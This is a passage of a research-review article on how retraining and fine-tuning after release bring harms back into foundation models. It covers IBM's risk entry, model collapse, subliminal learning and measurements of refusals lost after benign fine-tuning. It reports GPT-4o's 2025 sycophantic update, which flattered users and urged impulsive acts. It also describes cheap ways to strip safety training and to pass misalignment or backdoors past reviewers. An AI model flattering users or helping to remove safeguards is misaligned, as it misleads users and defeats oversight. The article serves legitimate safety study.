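# Downstream retraining risk: how retraining and fine-tuning can bring harms back into a foundation model

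## What does "downstream retraining" mean?

Downstream retraining risk is the risk that training a foundation model further after its release will introduce harmful or other unwanted behaviour. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and other people adapt to many uses, such as chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service tools. The phrase can describe two processes: a company may feed text generated by its deployed model back into training data, or someone may train a released model further for a new purpose and make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

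Both processes act on a model that has already been through several stages of training. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps for the models in ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that also store everything else the model has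 learned.

A downstream developer is a person or organisation that adapts or deploys a model after someone else has built and released it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and change them. One common way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning changes the weights again, so it may also change the effects of earlier safety training.

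### IBM's entry and its new name

The risk's name comes from IBM's *Foundation models* (2024), a white paper from the company's AI Ethics Board dated February of that year. The white paper lists "downstream-based retraining" among the risks of the training and tuning phase. The board filed it under "value alignment" and marked it "New", its label for risks that arise from the generative abilities of foundation models. The white paper became the basis for the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's online catalogue of AI risks, which includes an entry with nearly the same wording, IBM's *Downstream retraining risk for AI*.

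IBM's definition covers retraining a model on undesirable output from downstream applications, such as inaccurate text, inappropriate text and users' content. IBM reasons that if nobody vets this output first, more of it will end up in the training or tuning data, and the retrained model may then generate more of it.

By 12 December 2024 IBM had renamed the entry *Improper retraining risk for AI*. The new version keeps the argument about vetting but drops the word "downstream" from the title and text, and now covers "generated output" in general. It also drops the legal warnings. In the 2024 white paper, IBM had told businesses to expect legal consequences or damage to their reputation if a model misbehaved, and fines if they broke data transfer laws. Those warnings make most sense for users' content, because a company that retrains a model on an answer containing a customer's details has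 moved that customer's data into a training set. The later text mentions only unexpected model behaviour and further undesirable output. IBM also changed the label from "New" to "Amplified by generative AI", which puts the risk among older ones that generative models make worse.

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, March 2025), the paper that describes the catalogue, keeps the new name, "Improper retraining", and classifies the risk under training data. The May 2025 revision of *Improper retraining risk for AI* is also listed under "Training data risks".

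That classification fits, because in both wordings the problem starts with bad text in the data. Neither wording describes a developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless examples and finds that it refuses less often afterwards, so IBM's entry is not evidence for that problem.

### The output-reuse loop

Output reuse, the process IBM describes, means using text that a deployed model generated as training data. Suppose, for example, that a company runs a customer-support assistant on a foundation model.

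1. The assistant answers customers, and the company logs the answers.
2. The company picks 10,000 logged answers as examples for the next round of fine-tuning. Of these, 2%, or 200, are undesirable: a wrong refund rule, say, or an insult, or another customer's address.
3. Reviewers read the answers and catch 80% of the bad ones. They remove 160, and 40 remain.
4. The company fine-tunes the model on what is left, deploys the new version and starts logging again.

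If a share *p* of *N* answers is undesirable and review catches a share *c* of those, it misses *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) of them, here 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 40. Without review, all 200 undesirable answers would get through.

This counts bad examples but doesn't measure how much harm they do, so forty outdated opening hours give the same number as forty pieces of dangerous medical advice. The arithmetic alone also doesn't imply that each round of retraining makes the model worse. The 40 bad answers make up about 0.4% of the 9,840 that remain, whereas 2% of the assistant's own answers were bad, so a model that simply imitated the average of its new data would improve.

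The loop needs some further mechanism to make things worse. One possibility is that the faults left after review are the kinds reviewers tend to miss, perhaps false statements in confident, fluent prose, so each round would train the model on those kinds of faults. Another is that a few examples may influence the model out of proportion to their number. IBM measures neither effect, and its only example is a phenomenon called model collapse.

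### Model collapse is a different fault

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models over successive generations, each trained on text or images that the previous one produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and a late phase. In the early phase, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In the late phase, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has far less variety.

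The main cause is sampling. Suppose a certain kind of sentence makes up one in 10,000 of the original texts, and a model generates 10,000 texts for its successor. The chance that none of them contains this kind of sentence is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If that happens and the successor copies its data exactly, it will give this kind of sentence a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. Errors in how a network represents and learns its data add to this loss.

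Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia text, had it generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. Performance fell when they kept none of the original text, although each generation could still learn part of the task. The drop was minor when they mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round.

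The effect of retraining depends heavily on how much original data stays in the mix. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pretrained sequences of small language models on short children's stories. They either replaced the dataset with each generation's output or added that output to the original data and all earlier output. Replacing the data raised test error at every model size they tried, while accumulating it kept the error level or lowered it.

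They also proved the contrast for a simple linear model. Under replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under accumulation, the contribution of round *i* shrinks as 1/*i*², so the total never exceeds about 1.65 times the first round's contribution, however many rounds follow. Growing the dataset does not limit the error if the data consists only of the latest model's output, because the contributions then shrink as 1/*i* and their sum rises slowly without limit.

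In the accumulation study, however, models that generate pictures of faces still got slowly worse even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear. In *Position*, which shares authors with that study, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They argue that the most catastrophic forecasts unrealistically assume developers throw away all earlier data, but they still regard the loss of rare data as a real threat.

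Later work reaches similar conclusions. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which studies pretraining rather than fine-tuning, reports that a single round of training on generated text does not necessarily harm a large model, though training on textbook-style generated text did show signs of collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that repeated training stays stable once the ratio of human to generated data exceeds a threshold.

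All this concerns lost variety, which is a poor proxy for returning harm. A collapsed model can be dull and repetitive but still polite, and a model can pick up dangerous advice from 40 bad answers without losing any variety. Mixing in human text to prevent collapse would not remove those answers. The two problems do overlap in some ways. Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations also produced text that the original model never would have, which is closer to IBM's worry about inaccurate output. Refusals are also presumably rare in the logs of an ordinary support tool, so they might be among the rare cases that vanish. Neither the Wikipedia experiment nor the one with children's stories tested whether refusals disappear.

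### What reviewers cannot see

IBM's remedy for output reuse is human vetting, which works only on faults that show in the text. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, directly challenges this remedy because a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling it that it loves cats. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and discard any output that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, even though a reviewer who read all of its training data would have found only numbers.

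Harmful traits can also pass from teacher to student. In the 2025 work, as summarised by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, students inherited misaligned behaviour from the numbers, code or written reasoning of a misaligned teacher. In their own experiments, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, they fine-tuned a teacher on bad answers in one narrow area, then had a student that started from the same original model learn from the teacher on benign prompts. The misalignment carried over. They conclude that safety here depends on the teacher as well as on what the data contain. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, can transfer too, though the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up.

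The parallel with output reuse is fairly close, because a company that retrains a model on that model's logged answers also has a teacher and a student with a common origin. Like the cat-loving teacher, deployed assistants run under system prompts, and whatever a prompt encourages could in principle leave traces in the logs. *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, an article from IBM's news outlet, IBM Think, reported that normal filtering or inspection would miss such signals. The 80% catch rate in the invented example does not apply to this kind of fault.

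How often this would happen in practice is much less certain. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small added update whose "rank" sets how complex it can be. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, faded at low and high ones, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. In one test with Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt at test time matched the one in training. With no system prompt at test time, the share was 12.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, a model from Meta.

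These results suggest that subliminal learning is unreliable, but they do not rule it out. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned OpenAI's models through its own service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so their findings do not show whether misalignment survives full training. Vetting the data is still worthwhile because it removes faults that people can recognise, but it cannot guarantee that the data carry nothing else.

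### When users' ratings go back into training

A company can also feed deployment data into training without reusing any generated text. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

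Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had already acknowledged focusing too much on short-term feedback. The later diagnosis is tentative, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called it an early assessment.

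This case is related to output reuse but is not an instance of it, because the ratings scored answers and no old answers became training text. It still bears on vetting because it shows that human approval is a safeguard only if people are checking for the right thing. The people who pressed thumbs-up were, in a sense, reviewers, but they approved of what they liked. OpenAI's prelaunch tests with a small group of users looked good for the same reason, while some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

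### Safety lost through fine-tuning

The other meaning of downstream retraining is fine-tuning by downstream providers, which can cause harm even without the bad answers, hidden traits or misleading scores discussed so far. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risks for people who write technical standards, in particular for the EU's AI Act. One entry is "Degrading safety training due to benign fine-tuning". When providers fine-tune a model to suit their needs, it can become more likely to produce undesired or harmful output, even if the data are harmless and in common use.

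Benign fine-tuning here means fine-tuning on data with no harmful content and no intent to weaken safety. Gipiškis and colleagues give separate entries to the malicious fine-tuning of open-weight models and to the deliberate poisoning of fine-tuning datasets. Their catalogue does not rank risks by likelihood or severity, so the entry on benign fine-tuning establishes that the problem is distinct but not how large it is. Qi and colleagues had measured the problem in 2023.

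The support company would face both problems. Suppose its reviewers caught all 200 undesirable answers. The remaining 9,800 would be accurate, courteous and free of private details, which would address IBM's concern. But fine-tuning the model on them could still make the assistant more willing to help with a harmful request.

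## How much safety does fine-tuning remove?

Fine-tuning on harmless data has left some models answering most harmful requests, others about as safe as before, and a few safer. Much of this variation is real, because the outcome depends on the model, the data and the training settings. Some of it comes from the tests, which use different requests and judges and can count a garbled answer as a dangerous one.

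### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran the experiments that most later work builds on. They used two models current in 2023: GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that the two companies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 read each request and answer alongside the usage policy and scored the answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answer scored 5.

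The researchers first trained each model on ten openly harmful examples, each pairing a harmful request with a harmful answer, for five epochs (passes through the data). This undid most of the safety training in GPT-3.5 Turbo and cost less than $0.20. Disguised data with no openly harmful wording could do nearly as much damage, so screening for harmful text will not catch every malicious dataset.

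They then fine-tuned the models for one epoch on data that no reviewer would object to. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of everyday instructions, such as naming the three primary colours, with answers. LLaVA-Instruct pairs instructions with images, and they used it only on Llama-2, to which they attached an image encoder.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate before and after |
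|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ within a column because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's worst-scoring answers from about 18 to about 105 out of 330. That increase is large but far smaller than the effect of ten harmful examples, and about two-thirds of the requests still did not get a worst-scoring answer. The rate leaves out answers that scored 4, so it does not count all unsafe answers.

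The Llama-2 runs on harmless data used the officially recommended settings. When Qi and colleagues changed those settings, the harmfulness rate rose with a higher learning rate, which makes each update move the weights further, and with a smaller batch, which bases each update on fewer examples. Training for more epochs did not necessarily raise it.

### A hundred harmless examples

The settings matter for interpreting a more dramatic result from September 2026. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the same set of harmful requests to two newer open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely, according to a judge. Researchers use this term even when nobody is attacking the model.

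Training on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen. Training on 100 Dolly examples raised it to 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen. The rates were no higher after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples than after 100, at 71.2% for Llama and 57.9% for Qwen.

The training settings may help explain why 100 examples did so much. Training went through the examples five times in batches of 20, which makes 100 × 5 / 20 = 25 updates to all of the model's weights. The learning rate was two and a half times the one Qi and colleagues had used to fine-tune Llama-2 on harmless data, and the batches were less than a sixth of the size. Both changes had made the damage worse in 2023. A developer with a tiny dataset might well pick such settings, so the result is relevant to practice, but it is closer to a bad case than a typical one.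 It also can't be compared with the 16.1% for Llama-2 to show that safety training has become more fragile, because one figure counts every unsafe answer and the other counts only the worst.

More safety training beforehand gave surprisingly little protection. Guo and colleagues trained some copies of the models on 256 further examples of refusals, and others on about 10,000. All of these copies had an attack success rate of 0% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the rate rose to 85.7% for the Llama copy trained on 256 extra refusals, which was worse than ordinary Llama, and to 59.6% for the one trained on about 10,000.

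Broad damage to the model explains at most part of the loss of refusals. After the 100 examples, Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which is a serious loss. But Qwen's fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, and its score on a reading-comprehension test barely changed, yet its attack success rate rose by 56 points. Broad damage becomes a better explanation with more training. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28.0% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its attack success rate was 71.2% at that point, but the model had much more wrong with it than weak refusals.

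These experiments cover two mid-sized models, in English, with two runs of each set-up. They show that fine-tuning on a small, harmless dataset can remove most of a model's refusals, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning does so.

### When the loss almost disappears

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) started from the same Llama-3.1-8B and found hardly any lasting loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, they argue that safety researchers often choose their training settings arbitrarily, whereas a working developer picks the settings that make the model best at its new task. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. These were Alpaca and four datasets with answers that could be checked (school mathematics, science problems with reasoning, multiple-choice science and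 yes/no reading questions). They tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks, with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as the main judge.

Safety usually fell in the first epoch or two and then recovered. Task accuracy was generally highest at the end of the fifth epoch, so a developer would most likely deploy a version that was past the worst of the safety loss. Averaged over the training settings, both 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they began, but the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, finished less safe. Qwen3-4B started with an attack success rate of 27%, and fine-tuning generally made it safer.

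For Llama-3.1-8B, the starting rate was 5.1%. Among the versions with the best accuracy on each task, the rate ranged from 3.6% after fine-tuning on the science problems to 7.8% after fine-tuning on the yes/no questions, far below 75.4%.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap, including the prompts, judge, training data and settings. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used only LoRA rather than training all the weights, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Guo and colleagues still saw a large rise in Llama's attack success rate when they used LoRA on 5,000 examples. No experiment here changes these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so the cause remains unknown.

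After training on the multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B's measured attack success rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, but this increase was largely a measurement error. The training had taught the Qwen models to answer with a single letter, even in response to harmful requests. Such an answer gives no harmful help, but Llama Guard marked many of them unsafe, probably because they looked nothing like the conversations it had learned from. A developer would want to know that the model had lost the ability to hold a normal conversation, but the higher score mostly reflected that problem rather than a loss of safety.

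The choice of test can even reverse the conclusion. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the model was clearly safer than the original on prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 harmful requests, but less safe on a set of unambiguously harmful prompts from BeaverTails.

They also compared Llama Guard with a judge that only checks whether the model complied. Compliance was generally more common than harm, because a model can respond to a harmful request with something safe, such as general information or a warning. A test that counts refusals will therefore tend to make a model look less safe than one that checks the content of its answers.

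### The same training can give different scores

Chance adds to the uncertainty, because a number called the random seed determines random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating every run with five seeds. They then counted how many SORRY-Bench requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests with the same data and settings.

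Randomness in how a model writes its answers also affects the results. At a temperature of 0, a model always chooses its most likely next word, and at higher temperatures it sometimes chooses others. Llama fulfilled more harmful requests on average at 0.7 than at 0, although the ranges across seeds overlapped. Mistral showed no clear difference. When the same fine-tuned model was tested five times at 0.7, its totals varied more than the original model's did, so a change of a few points in a single run is weak evidence that a model's safety has changed.

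The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. For every combination of open-weight model and dataset that Fraser and colleagues tried, fine-tuning made the model fulfil substantially more harmful requests. But GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer after they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service on the same kind of data. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service, though outsiders cannot see which ones. The 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo may therefore no longer describe a model that a company fine-tunes through its provider.

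In one of their comparisons, Llama lost much less safety when it trained on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions than when it trained on the answers in the original datasets. The support company that retrains its assistant on logged answers would also be using its own model's output, so its safety loss might be smaller than the headline figures. The comparison is imperfect, because the assistant wrote its logged answers under a system prompt and on a narrow range of subjects.

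A safety test run only in English can miss a change that appears in another language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on each version. Including repeats and variations, they examined 357 models. They also translated SORRY-Bench to test each model in English and in the language of its training data.

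Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight model from Google, hardly changed on the English test after English fine-tuning. After Portuguese fine-tuning, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had, although from a low starting point. On the English test, the versions fine-tuned in other languages generally complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. A developer who adapted this model for Portuguese speakers and tested it only in English could easily conclude that it was still safe.

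The smaller Gemma-3-1B changed far more. Its compliance on the English test rose from 30.2% to 65.5% after English training and to 76.8% after Hindi training. Hawkins and colleagues had chosen settings that let the models change a lot. With a gentler setting, compliance after English training still rose markedly, but only to 44.1%.

Qwen3-0.6B, by contrast, became less likely to comply with harmful requests after English training, with its rate falling from 83.2% to 69.8%. This may reflect a general decline in the model rather than better safety, because it also became less likely to comply with harmless requests. Across the six models, changes in safety were not consistently related to changes in scores on a short version of MMLU. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' Qwen results, which showed that a model can lose its refusals while keeping its general knowledge.

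Fine-tuning can also weaken safety in models that take spoken questions. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reports that attacks on one of the models it tested, Kimi-Audio, succeeded 4.6% of the time before fine-tuning. The rate was 5.4% after training on a random quarter of a harmless dataset, 2.9% after a random half and 32.7% after a random three-quarters. With results this uneven, a single trial could make the same dataset look safe or dangerous to train on.

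### Fine-tuned models that people have published

In all of these experiments, researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. Han and Takahashi (*Safety Direction Adapter*, 2026) instead tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They gave each model a safety score from 0 to 100, averaged over five sets of harmful prompts, and compared it with the score of the official instruction-trained version. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote.

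Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.9 points lower on average than the official version. Not all eight are ordinary fine-tunes, so the average doesn't measure the effect of ordinary fine-tuning alone.

| Relative of Llama-3.2-1B | Safety points lost |
|---|---|
| Model before instruction training | 17.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO, trained on a content-safety dataset | 14.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC, for calling software functions | 5.7 |
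| Code-instruct, for programming | 3.1 |
| CyberXP, for assessing cyber threats | 2.0 |
| Abliterated, with refusals deliberately removed | 1.9 |
| APIGen, for generating calls to software | 1.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct, for step-by-step answers | −6.2 (safer) |

The model at the top of the table is the base model from which Meta made the official version. It never had the official version's instruction training, so it cannot have lost safety through later fine-tuning. Without it, the mean loss is about 3.1 points. Aegis-SFT-DPO accounts for most of that loss, and the other six models lose an average of 1.25 points.

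The "abliterated" model lost only 1.9 points, even though somebody had removed its refusals on purpose. This suggests that the score is a crude measure, at least for a model this small, whose official version scored only 55.8 out of 100. Another weakness is that all three judges agreed on just 22.4% of answers, and the majority sometimes counted an answer as harmful even though it opened with an apology and a refusal. Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the differences as rough guides.

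Four relatives of Qwen3-1.7B were 0.7 points safer on average, but a programming model lost 13.5 points while a tool-using model gained 18.5. All four refused more harmless requests (over-refusal) than the official model did. The tool-using model refused far more, so part of its apparent safety may be a general reluctance to answer.

The losses were also small for the larger models. On average, four relatives of Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing and four of Qwen3.5-27B lost 2.3 points, even though both groups included models whose makers had tried to weaken refusals.

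These point losses can't be converted into the percentages from the laboratory experiments. With no further training, the official Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 6.2% in Guo and colleagues' test and 5.1% in Vishnubhotla and colleagues'. Han and Takahashi gave it a safety score of 64.6, which corresponds to an average rate of 35.4%, on prompts that included jailbreaks (requests worded to trick a model into answering). The only safe comparison is between a model's scores on the same test before and after fine-tuning.

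The audit also does not show what share of public fine-tunes are unsafe. Han and Takahashi picked models with well-documented training and aimed for variety, including some that people had made unsafe on purpose, so their averages describe only these models, not the thousands of others on the platform.

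## Why can harmless training data weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning rewards a model only for giving the answers in the new dataset. If that dataset contains no harmful requests, the training doesn't test whether the model still refuses them. Researchers agree on this but disagree about why refusals weaken so easily when a model often keeps most of its other abilities.

### The training objective

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a request *x*, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along an answer *y* gives the probability of the whole answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, θ, to minimise the average negative log-likelihood of the *N* target answers:

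*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ)

A target answer with a probability of 0.5 adds −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the answer adds only about 0.11. Two models that give the target answers the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one refuses every harmful request and the other refuses none.

A developer could add a second term to this objective: the loss on a set of safety examples, multiplied by a strength λ. Ordinary fine-tuning sets λ to zero. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove an upper limit on how much the extra term can reduce task performance. The limit is a sum over the inputs that appear in both the safety data and the task data. If the two share no inputs, the sum is zero, so a flexible enough model could learn the task perfectly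 and keep its safety training. Training on harmless data can therefore remove refusals, but it does not have to. The proof shows only what is possible in principle, and the paper's experiments used a general instruction dataset in place of real safety data, so they did not measure refusals.

A modest change inside the model can have a large effect on refusals because of how models turn scores into probabilities. Suppose a model can either "refuse" or "comply" with a harmful request, and gives each option a score called a logit. If "refuse" leads by *d* logits, the chance of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A lead of 2 gives 88%. If fine-tuning shifts the scores by 3, so that "refuse" trails by 1, the chance falls to 27%. For a model that started with a lead of 6, the same shift would lower the chance only from 99.8% to 95%, but a further shift of 4 would lower it to 27%.

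Real models can show a similar delay. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. Throughout training, the weights drifted in a "danger" direction, the direction in which training on harmful examples had moved them. The drift was fast at first, but a safety score from a separate model fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed, and the score dropped below 1.

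### What the rival explanations predict

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why harmless examples make the weights drift in this direction, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Forgetting: learning the new task overwrites earlier training | Methods that protect old skills will protect refusals |
| Shallow safety training: it mainly changes the first words of an answer | Holding those first words steady will protect refusals |
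| Conflicting examples: some harmless examples push the weights against safety training | Leaving those examples out will prevent most of the damage |
| Similarity: the new data resembles the data used for safety training | Safety training on dissimilar data will last longer |
| Poor settings: training changes the weights too aggressively | Gentler settings will prevent most of the damage with the same data |

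These explanations can all be partly true. For example, forgetting could mainly affect the first words of an answer, and poor training settings could make it worse.

### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety training as the old skill and the user's data as the new one. They borrowed several methods from research on forgetting, such as penalising changes to weights that matter for safety, or rehearsing stored safety examples. These methods consistently led to lower attack success rates than standard fine-tuning across three tasks and three model families. That result fits the idea that forgetting weakens refusals, but rehearsing refusals would probably help whatever the cause of the loss.

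Forgetting also doesn't explain why models lose refusals before other skills. Guo and colleagues studied this by training their models on other material before the 100 Alpaca examples. Training on news articles raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of the articles' content from 32.1 to 39.4, and the Alpaca training then lowered it only to 37.9. The model kept about four-fifths of its gain, whereas the same Alpaca training removed most of its refusals. The contrast was less clear for Llama-3.1-8B, whose news score ended up below where it had started.

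### The first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly teaches a model to begin with a refusal, and that the rest of the answer follows from that beginning. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Researchers tested how much refusals depend on the opening words of an answer. The base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. The rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained version gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

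Ordinary instruction data could undo this shortcut because its answers seldom open with an apology. Training on it makes direct openings more likely, and some of that change may carry over to harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty that kept the first five tokens close to the original model's choices and constrained later tokens much less. After ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 23.4% of requests. With the penalty, it did so for 3.2%, and the quality of the summaries hardly changed. The test was less informative for Google's Gemma, because ordinary fine-tuning on the summaries had raised its rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

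He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples and measured an attack success rate of 13.0%. When they put the same answers into list form, for example by adding "1." at the start, the rate after training rose to 55.5%. Subject matter can't explain the difference, because it hadn't changed. The researchers suggest that such data may lead the model to begin its response with the first item of a list instead of an apology.

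### Whether particular examples do the damage

The main aim of that study was to find which harmless examples weaken safety most. The gradient for a training example points in the direction in weight space that raises the loss on that example fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If *g* is the gradient for a harmless example, *h* is the gradient for a harmful one and η is the learning rate, one small step on the harmless example lowers the loss on the harmful one by about η(*g* · *h*). When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, this product is positive, so learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful answer more likely.

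He and colleagues scored each Alpaca example by how closely its gradient matched those of harmful answers, minus how closely it matched those of safe answers to the same requests. The attack success rate was 66.5% after training on the 100 highest-scoring examples and 3.8% after training on the 100 lowest. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, ranked examples by how unusual they were for the model and also found that some weakened safety far more than others. In their test, training on 100 random Alpaca examples barely changed Llama-2's average harmfulness score, which went from 1.18 to 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5.

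Guo and colleagues then tested whether refusals survive without the conflicting examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, random Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 76.2% in this test. The 100 examples that conflicted least with safety still gave 52.7% when chosen by a gradient ranking based on He and colleagues' work, and 66.7% when chosen by Guan and colleagues' ranking. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects the severity of the damage but is not necessary for it.

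The second half of that conclusion is less secure than it looks. Guo and colleagues say their gradient ranking compared examples only with harmful answers, not with safe ones. He and colleagues had tried such a one-sided ranking, and it failed to sort the examples. The lowest-ranked gave 53.1%, more than the 46.6% for the highest-ranked. Only a ranking that used both comparisons found the examples that left Llama-2 at 3.8%. The examples that Guo and colleagues treated as low in conflict may therefore have conflicted with safety in ways their ranking missed. Running the ranking with both comparisons on Llama-3.1 would be a fairer test.

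The two teams also got very different results from random examples, 13.0% and 76.2%, although they used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Some of the gap probably comes from using different models, since He and colleagues measured 25.9% for Llama-3-8B, which is more closely related to the model Guo and colleagues used. The teams also used different harmful requests and judges, and He and colleagues counted only answers with the worst score.

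### Similar data and poor settings

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, looked at the safety data instead. They safety-trained copies of the base Llama-2-7B on either the 5,000 safety examples most similar to Alpaca or the 5,000 least similar, then fine-tuned each copy on Alpaca. The attack success rate was 44.67% for the copy trained on similar data and 39.67% for the other, a small difference in the predicted direction. The study's headline gap of 10.33 points comes from a run that also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The amount of safety data seems to matter more than its similarity, since training on all of the roughly 7,700 examples lowered the rate to 32.33%. With only 1,000 examples the pattern did not hold, and a random selection did worse than the most similar one.

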